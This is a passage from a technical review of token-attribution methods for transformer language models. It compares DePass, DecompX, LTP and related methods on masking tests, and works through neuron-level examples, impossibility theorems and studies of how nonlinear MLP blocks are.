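Hong and colleagues tested DePass on Llama-2-13b-chat with factual prompts (Known_1000) and indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, which ask who receives an object. They compared it with gradient times input, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a sampling method related to Shapley values) and three attention-based scores, including rollout. They didn't compare it with DecompX or relevance propagation, which also divide MLP outputs among tokens, so we can't tell from this experiment whether DePass does better than these earlier methods.

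When Hong and colleagues removed the top tokens, the probability of the correct answer changed substantially more under DePass than under the other methods, on both tasks. When they kept only the top tokens, all methods gave similar results, and the attention-based scores did slightly better. They attribute this partly to the test, since most methods find the few tokens needed to recover the answer. In further tests on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they also found that DePass identifies important tokens well.

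Their measure differs from AOPC in one important way. They divide the change in probability by the original probability and take the absolute value:

Δp = | p(original) − p(changed) | / p(original)

A rise in probability therefore counts as much as a fall of the same size. If the answer has a probability of 0.4 and masking a token raises it to 0.7, the score is 0.75, the same as if the probability had fallen to 0.1. A method would get credit for giving high ranks to tokens that oppose the answer. Large rises may be rare on prompts that the model answers confidently, but on other prompts the measure can reward a wrong ranking.

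Jantsch and colleagues tested DePass independently on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but as a competitor to their own method, LTP. They replaced the embeddings of masked tokens with zeros, whereas Hong and colleagues deleted the tokens and joined the rest. The scores are again the area for keeping the top tokens minus the area for removing them.

| Method | Facts (Known_1000) | Questions about a text (SQuAD) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
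|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

DePass does worse on all three tasks than mean attention, which ignores the MLP blocks. On the film reviews, DePass also does worse than a random order. Most of that gap comes from the test that keeps the top tokens, where DePass has an area of 69.65 and a random order has 85.93.

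The result on facts from Jantsch and colleagues conflicts with that of Hong and colleagues, even for removing the top tokens, the test in which DePass did best in the latter's experiments. Jantsch and colleagues found that removing the tokens ranked highest by mean attention disrupts the answer more than removing those ranked highest by DePass. The two groups used the same dataset but different models, masking procedures and measures, any of which could explain the disagreement. They may also have implemented DePass's rule for gated neurons differently, since its equations cover only ungated MLPs.

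LTP does cover the MLP blocks, and it leads on all three tasks. Its lead over mean attention is only 2.4 points on SQuAD, where the answer usually depends on one short passage, but almost 19 points on the film reviews. Jantsch and colleagues suggest that attention weights are enough to locate a single passage, but that a method must also follow the content of the vectors when the evidence is spread over many words. Their explanation fits these results, but LTP also passes credit through the attention weights, so its lead can't be attributed to the MLP blocks.

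### Tests of DecompX by other researchers

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) compared DecompX with seven other methods on classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The seven included methods that Modarressi and colleagues had left out, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, which mask many combinations of tokens and fit a simple model to the results. The paper found that rescaling each AOPC score to the range possible for that model and text can change how the models rank. DecompX's AOPC scores on BERT and RoBERTa, for example, are therefore not directly comparable.

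*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) measures how well attribution scores agree with the words that human annotators marked as reasons for the label. It tests sentiment classifiers based on BigBird-RoBERTa, a variant of RoBERTa for longer texts. On a scale from 0 to 100, ALTI scored 59.0, DecompX 58.5 with the classification head and 57.5 without it, and attention in the top layer 35.6. Removing the head lowered DecompX's score by only 1 point here, but it lowered AOPC by 0.339 on SST-2 in the tests by Modarressi and colleagues. Agreement with people does not measure faithfulness, because a classifier may rely on words that no person would choose.

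Another experiment by Ferreira and colleagues is more informative about what a method can detect. They trained classifiers to give high top-layer attention to the words that people had marked.

| Agreement with human annotations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| DecompX with the head | 58.5 | 58.4 |
| DecompX without the head | 57.5 | 57.8 |

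They conclude that the classifier learned to make its top-layer attention look right without relying more on those words. The DecompX scores, which cover every layer and component, barely changed. The ALTI scores, which cover every layer but only the attention blocks, changed by 5.5 points. This is some evidence that attention alone is misleading when training targets it directly. The evidence is indirect because nobody knows independently which words these classifiers used.

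The result least favourable to DecompX comes from *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam et al., 2025), which shortened prompts for five large language models by deleting the tokens with the lowest scores. The scores came from GlobEnc and DecompX, each applied to a BERT model with 110 million parameters. GlobEnc's selections worked better for nearly all the sentiment and question-answering prompts, but DecompX's worked better for mathematical reasoning. With half of the tokens left, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 53% of the mathematical problems with DecompX's selection and 33% with GlobEnc's, compared with 96% for the full prompts.

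For sentiment, they also kept random tokens and the lowest-ranked tokens. These are o3-mini's accuracies with half of the tokens left, compared with about 0.96 with the full prompt.

| Tokens kept | GlobEnc | DecompX |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked half | 0.932 | 0.641 |
| Random half | 0.886 | 0.893 |
| Lowest-ranked half | 0.626 | 0.696 |

GlobEnc's ranking gives the expected order, but with DecompX the highest-ranked half is worse than a random half and even slightly worse than the lowest-ranked half. Raiyan and colleagues suggest that DecompX's scores may be too detailed for the models on tasks other than reasoning.

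The signs of the scores are another possible explanation. DecompX explains one class at a time, so if the scores always referred to the class "positive", the highest-ranked half of a negative review would contain its most favourable words, and the language model would misclassify many negative reviews. It would also misclassify many positive reviews when given the lowest-ranked half, which would contain their least favourable words. A random half would preserve the balance of favourable and unfavourable words. This would produce the pattern in the table, and GlobEnc would not have this problem because its scores have no sign.

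The scores describe what mattered to a small BERT model, while the accuracies belong to much larger models, so the experiment does not test faithfulness. Raiyan and colleagues list the mismatch between models among their limitations. GlobEnc and DecompX also differ in several ways besides the MLP block, so the result gives no reason to leave the block out.

### What masking tests can measure

A text with half its words missing is unlike most training data, so a change in the prediction may come from the missing information or from the unfamiliar input. Modarressi and colleagues reduce this problem by using the mask symbol, which was part of BERT's pre-training. GPT-2 has no such symbol, so Edin and colleagues used its end-of-text symbol instead. Deleting tokens, as Hong and colleagues do, can leave a prompt that no longer reads as a sentence, and the zero vector that Jantsch and colleagues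 insert may not resemble any real token's embedding. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which uses comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a normalized AOPC on six language models, also warns that deletion can make inputs unlike those the model was trained on.

Jantsch and colleagues checked whether zeroing distorted their results for attention heads, but their paper has no such check for the token scores. They compared their scores for 1,024 heads with the effect of replacing each head's output directly. The rank correlation was 0.905 among the heads that had a real effect. Over all heads it was 0.39, because about 900 had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise.

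The best possible AOPC also depends on the model. Edin and colleagues show this with small formulas whose four inputs are all 1 and whose output is 1. One formula adds the inputs with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and another uses 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Each input's correct contribution is its weight. Removing the inputs in the correct order, from largest weight to smallest, gives an AOPC of 0.75 for the first formula and 0.90 for the second, because the second depends mostly on one input.

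Interactions between tokens change the limits too. Modarressi and colleagues give the example "The movie was great and amusing". Removing only "great" or only "amusing" may not change the sentiment, because the other word still supports it. A test that removes one word at a time would conclude that neither matters, while a test that masks more and more words would detect their joint effect. Edin and colleagues compare a formula in which either of two inputs is enough with one that needs both:

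| Formula | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 · (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 · (x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.600 |
| 0.7 · (x₁ and x₂) + 0.3 · (x₃ and x₄) | 0.650 | 0.925 |

The worst ranking for the "and" formula scores higher than the best ranking for the "or" formula. To make scores comparable, Edin and colleagues rescale them for each text:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

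Rescaling an AOPC of 0.5 between each formula's lowest and highest possible scores gives 0.64 for the "or" formula and 0.27 for the formula that depends mostly on one input, whose limits are 0.35 and 0.90. Finding the exact limits means trying every order of the tokens, which is feasible only for short texts, so longer texts need an approximate search. The limits vary a lot between real models, with the highest possible AOPC averaging 0.3 for one and 0.8 for another on the same dataset.

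The comparison between DecompX with and without the MLP block mostly holds despite this objection, because both versions explain the same model on the same texts. Rescaling can't change which version scores better on a single text, but it can change the average over many texts, since texts with a narrow range then count for more. Comparisons between datasets are less reliable. When Modarressi and colleagues left out the MLP block, AOPC fell by 0.133 on SST-2 and by 0.066 on HateXplain. Each dataset has its own fine-tuned model with its own limits on AOPC, so these numbers don't show that the block matters twice as much for film reviews as for hate speech.

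## When does a split that adds up exactly still mislead?

An exact split misleads when a reader mistakes a token's contribution for the effect of removing the token. A contribution is a share of the output the model computed, while the effect of removal is the difference between that output and the one the model would have computed without the token. In a linear network the two are equal, but in a transformer they can differ by more than the whole output.

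### Two neurons

Suppose a ReLU neuron in a sentiment classifier responds to praise. In the phrase "not good", it receives 3 from "good" and −4 from "not". The pre-activation is −1, so the neuron outputs 0. The ratio of output to input is 0, so the ratio rule gives both tokens a contribution of 0. These contributions add up exactly to the output, but they don't show that the neuron would output 3 without "not".

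The same happens at every ReLU neuron with a negative pre-activation. All tokens get 0, including the one that kept the neuron from firing. GELU reduces the problem only slightly. With the same inputs it outputs −0.16, and the ratio rule assigns 0.48 to A and −0.63 to B, although removing B would raise the output by 3.15.

In the second neuron, tokens A and B each supply 1 and the bias is −1.5, so the ReLU outputs 0.5. AbsDot gives each token half of the bias, which leaves each with 0.25. But if either token were missing, the pre-activation would be −0.5 and the output would fall from 0.5 to 0.

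| | A, first neuron | B, first neuron | A, second neuron | B, second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied to the pre-activation | 3 | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio rule, with AbsDot for the bias | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Output with the token minus output without it | 0 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As in the earlier example of a gated neuron, the removal effects don't add up to the output, so no complete method could produce them. They sum to −3 in the first neuron, where the output is 0, and to 1 in the second, where it is 0.5. Shapley values show that B opposes A in the first neuron, but only at half strength, because B has an effect only when it is added after A. In the second neuron, Shapley values match the ratio rule with AbsDot. Keeping the bias separate would give each token 1, twice its removal effect.

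### Tokens that only steer

Frozen attention weights create the same gap on a larger scale. Suppose a head at the last position attends only to tokens A and B. A's value adds 2 to the output score per unit of attention, and B's subtracts 2. An earlier layer has carried information from a third token, C, to the last position, where it affects only the head's query. The head compares this vector with each token's key to set the attention weights. The weights are 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B when C is present, but removing C makes the query zero and the weights 0.5 each.

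| | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions with frozen weights | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Score if C were absent | 1 | −1 | | 0 |

C gets no credit, although the score would be 0 without it.

A frozen normalization divisor can hide a token's effect in a similar way. Suppose A contributes (3, 0) and C contributes (0, 4) to a vector that RMSNorm then rescales, and the output is the rescaled first coordinate. The root mean square is 3.54, so the output is 0.85, all of it attributed to A. Without C, the root mean square would be 2.12 and the output 1.41. C therefore lowers the output by 0.57, but its assigned contribution is 0. The error can also go the other way, as in the earlier example of a token that got four fifths of a normalized vector although removing it changed nothing.

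Steering is hard to credit to single tokens because it depends on pairs of them. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is the product of a query and a key. Both are sums of token contributions, so the score has one term for each pair of a token contributing to the query and a token contributing to the key. In the example, the score for A comes from the pair of C and A. AttnLRP and LTP send part of the relevance back through queries and keys, so they give single tokens some credit for steering.

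Other researchers try to explain the attention weights themselves. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) treat the reason each head attends where it does as a crucial part of finding circuits, and they built the tracing method ACC++ around it. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention patterns through interactions between learned features.

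### The case for freezing

Hong and colleagues freeze the attention scores and the neurons' activations to eliminate what they call second-order effects, in which one token changes how the network processes another. This leaves a first-order account of the computation on this text. The account is exact because the frozen network reproduces the model's output.

A split that adds up exactly is reasonable to want, and for some purposes it is better than a removal effect. Suppose two tokens each supply 3 to a tanh neuron. The neuron outputs 0.99999, and it would still output 0.995 if either token were removed. Each removal effect is about 0.005, which makes both tokens look unimportant. The ratio rule gives each token 0.5, which is a better answer to where the signal came from.

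Removing a feature also requires defining what it means for that feature to be absent. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, one can replace the absent feature with a reference value, or average the model's output over inputs that match on the remaining features. The two methods give the same values only when the features are statistically independent, and the words of a sentence are not. According to the survey, asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is therefore usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which properties one wants.

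It also distinguishes attribution from causal effects, the results of intervening on a feature, and warns that confusing the two is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses. In *DePass*, Hong and colleagues list "Faithfulness and Completeness" as one advantage of freezing. But freezing guarantees only completeness, and a complete method can still fail a masking test.

### Impossibility results

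Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods can do no better than guessing at how a model responds to a change in one feature. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness, which here means that the contributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline.
- Linearity, which means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the contribution that its own function would give it.

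Whole-model integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

Two models with a single feature can give the same contribution for that feature but respond in opposite directions when it increases. Let the feature have the value 1 and the baseline be 0, so completeness fixes the contribution at f(1) − f(0). The first model computes f(u) = u. The second starts at 0, rises to 1.5 at u = 0.5, then falls in a straight line through 1 at u = 1. The feature's contribution is 1 in both models. If the feature increases to 1.2, the first model's output rises to 1.2 and the second's falls to 0.8.

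The proof extends this to many features. For any behaviour near the input and any number, there is a model that behaves that way near the input and gives the feature that number as its contribution. The model only has to bend suitably between the input and the baseline. So if someone uses the contribution to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling, then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

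Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when it is absent. Each is taken for the model that makes it lowest. A coin toss gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

The theorem assumes a class of models rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, a condition neural networks meet. It is a worst-case result, so trained networks might be better behaved. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several datasets, none of them text, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing on both questions. Plain gradients and two other local methods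 sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

*DecompX* falls outside the theorem because its contributions add up to the output itself, with no baseline subtracted, and because they depend on the network's internal steps. The theorem also does not cover removing a token completely if the baseline is the absent token, since it requires part of the baseline to lie beyond the changes considered. ReLU neurons nevertheless show the same loss of information. A neuron that receives −1 from each of tokens A and B outputs 0 and gives both tokens 0, as does the neuron in "not good". Removing B leaves the first neuron's output at 0, but removing "not" raises the second's to 3. The shares of the pre-activation, −1 and −1 or 3 and −4, would distinguish the two neurons, but the ratio rule reduces them all to 0.

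*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness "overly restrictive" and argues that requiring it without a baseline leads to a contradiction. For example, if a model always outputs 5, the contributions must add up to 5 even though no feature affects the output. *DecompX* faces this problem with every bias and uses AbsDot to distribute the bias among the contributions. Separately, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Stability here means agreement between different trained models, so the result matters less for explaining one fixed transformer.

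Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding first what one wants to know about the model, then running the model repeatedly to find out.

### Scoring interactions between tokens

Methods that score groups of tokens as well as single ones can answer both questions at once. Each token gets a term for what it does alone, and each pair gets a term for whatever the single terms don't explain:

pair term = g(A and B) − g(A) − g(B) + g(neither)

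| Term | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 3 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 0 |
| A and B together | −3 | 0.5 |
| Output | 0 | 0.5 |

The terms add up to the output. A token's removal effect is the sum of all terms that include it, so B's effect in the first neuron is 0 − 3 = −3. B's Shapley value is its own term plus half the pair term, or −1.5. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) objects to this equal division because it doesn't account for which feature makes the interaction possible.

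Interaction scores have a longer history in language models than token decomposition. *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) introduced contextual decomposition for LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. The method splits each internal vector into a part that comes from a chosen phrase alone and a part that involves other words. It must then assign any product of the two parts to one of them. *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (2021) describes a generalized version that divides these products differently and captures the interactions more completely.

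The main problem is the number of terms, which doubles with each token and exceeds a million for 20 tokens. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them all. It masks random subsets of the input, records the model's output each time, fits decision trees to predict the output from the mask, and extracts the important interactions from the trees. This works because interactions tend to be nested. In tests on sentiment and image captioning, when a group of features was among the strongest interactions, over 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member also ranked among the strongest.

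Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, a regression that gives each word or sentence a single weight. On texts with new random masks, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs 15% to 25% more accurately, and it kept improving with more data where LASSO levelled off. So a single score per token has a limited ability to predict the effect of masking, even when it is fitted to do so. Butler and colleagues also cite earlier work in which SHAP had a negative R² on this kind of test, meaning that it predicted the outputs worse than their average would. SHAP's scores satisfy completeness, so they add up exactly, yet in that work they failed to predict the effect of removing parts of the text.

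Computing these scores takes many runs of the model. For an input of 128 sentences, the largest budget tested comes to 7,168 masked runs, compared with the equivalent of about 128 runs for a forward decomposition. The scores also describe the model's behaviour on heavily masked texts, which may differ from its behaviour when one word is missing.

### How nonlinear are MLP blocks in practice?

If an MLP block were linear apart from a constant, each token's part would pass through it independently, and removing a part from the block's input would remove exactly the corresponding part of its output. Two studies from 2026 measure how close trained blocks come to behaving this way.

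Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, recorded the inputs and outputs of every MLP block in three small models and computed the linear map that best predicts each block's outputs from its inputs. In the smallest GPT-2, this map explains 99.6% of the output variance at block 2 (counting from 0) but only 22% at block 8. Pythia-160m has the same size and activation function, but its explained variance changes very differently from block to block, so the architecture doesn't determine how linear a block is.

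The 99.6% figure overstates how linear block 2 is, because one output direction with very large values dominates the variance. For the median output dimension, the map explains only 16% of the variance.

Whipp also replaced the models' blocks with the linear maps and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse.

| Block replaced | Variance explained | Rise in perplexity |
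|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 1 | 95% | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160m, block 1 | 45% | 63 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 96% | 76 |
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), two blocks | 4% to 7% | 2.9 to 5.1 |

The variance explained by a fit is a weak guide to how much the nonlinearity matters for the output, because a good fit can ruin the model's predictions and a poor fit can leave them nearly intact.

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, measured perplexity in six models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Large, replacing any single MLP block with a linear map raised perplexity by at most 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the rise was 1.9% for layer 10 and 513% for layer 0. But small increases from replacing single blocks can combine into a large one. Replacing twelve middle blocks of GPT-2 Medium at once raised perplexity by 246% before any further training.

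Most positions hardly need the nonlinearity. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear map raised the prediction loss by a median of 0.003, but by 0.45 at the 95th percentile. Balogh listed 221 tokens that consistently needed the nonlinear block on one set of Wikipedia text. Of the 149 that appeared often enough in another set, only 47 consistently needed it there too. So a decomposition could be reliable on average but fail at a minority of positions that no list of words would identify in advance. This is a conjecture, because neither study computed token contributions.

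The studies also fit one linear map to many texts, while the frozen network is a different linear map for each text. A block can be strongly nonlinear across texts and still respond linearly when one token is removed. Even for a nearly linear neuron, the ratio rule can get the effect of removing a token wrong. GELU is close to a straight line between 0.5 and 1.5, but that line doesn't pass through the origin. Removing a token that supplies 0.5 to a neuron with a pre-activation of 1.5 lowers the output by 0.56, while the ratio rule gives the token 0.47.

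### Which earlier components switch a neuron on?

Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, studied what determines whether a neuron is active. They wrote each neuron's pre-activation as a sum of contributions from all earlier neurons, attention outputs and embeddings. They then scored each earlier component by

score = (alignment with the neuron's input weights)² × (variance of the component's activation)

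The activation is the one after normalization. Because the alignment is squared, a component that keeps a neuron off scores as high as one that switches it on. The ratio rule, by contrast, assigned no contribution to "not" in the first example.

The scores were tested by keeping the highest-scoring components and replacing the others with their average values. With 5% of the components kept, the altered pre-activations still separated active from inactive neurons with an AUROC above 0.9 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) in most layers of four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B. With a random 25% kept, the AUROC at the middle layers fell to between 0.7 and 0.86.

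The result suggests that we would have to check only a few components to explain why a neuron is silent. But Knittel and Pfister point out that their test shows only that the selected components are sufficient. If a neuron needs a pre-activation of 1 and two components each supply 5, either is sufficient without the other, so neither is necessary. They also took the normalization divisor from the unaltered run, so the test leaves out a component's effect on the divisor. And the components are neurons and attention outputs, each of which may mix information from many tokens.

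### Replacing the MLP block with a transcoder

A transcoder is a separate network trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input while using only a few active units, called features, at a time. Replacing the block with a transcoder lets an explanation follow a short list of features instead of thousands of neurons. With attention weights and normalization divisors frozen, each active feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, embeddings and error terms, so no ratio rule is needed between one feature and the next. The error terms hold whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, which keeps the total exact but leaves that part unexplained. Two problems of the frozen network remain. A token that affects the output only by changing attention weights still gets no credit, unless the method explains those weights separately, as Kamath and colleagues do. Each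 feature also still has an activation threshold, so if "good" would activate a feature but "not" keeps it below the threshold, the feature doesn't appear in the explanation.
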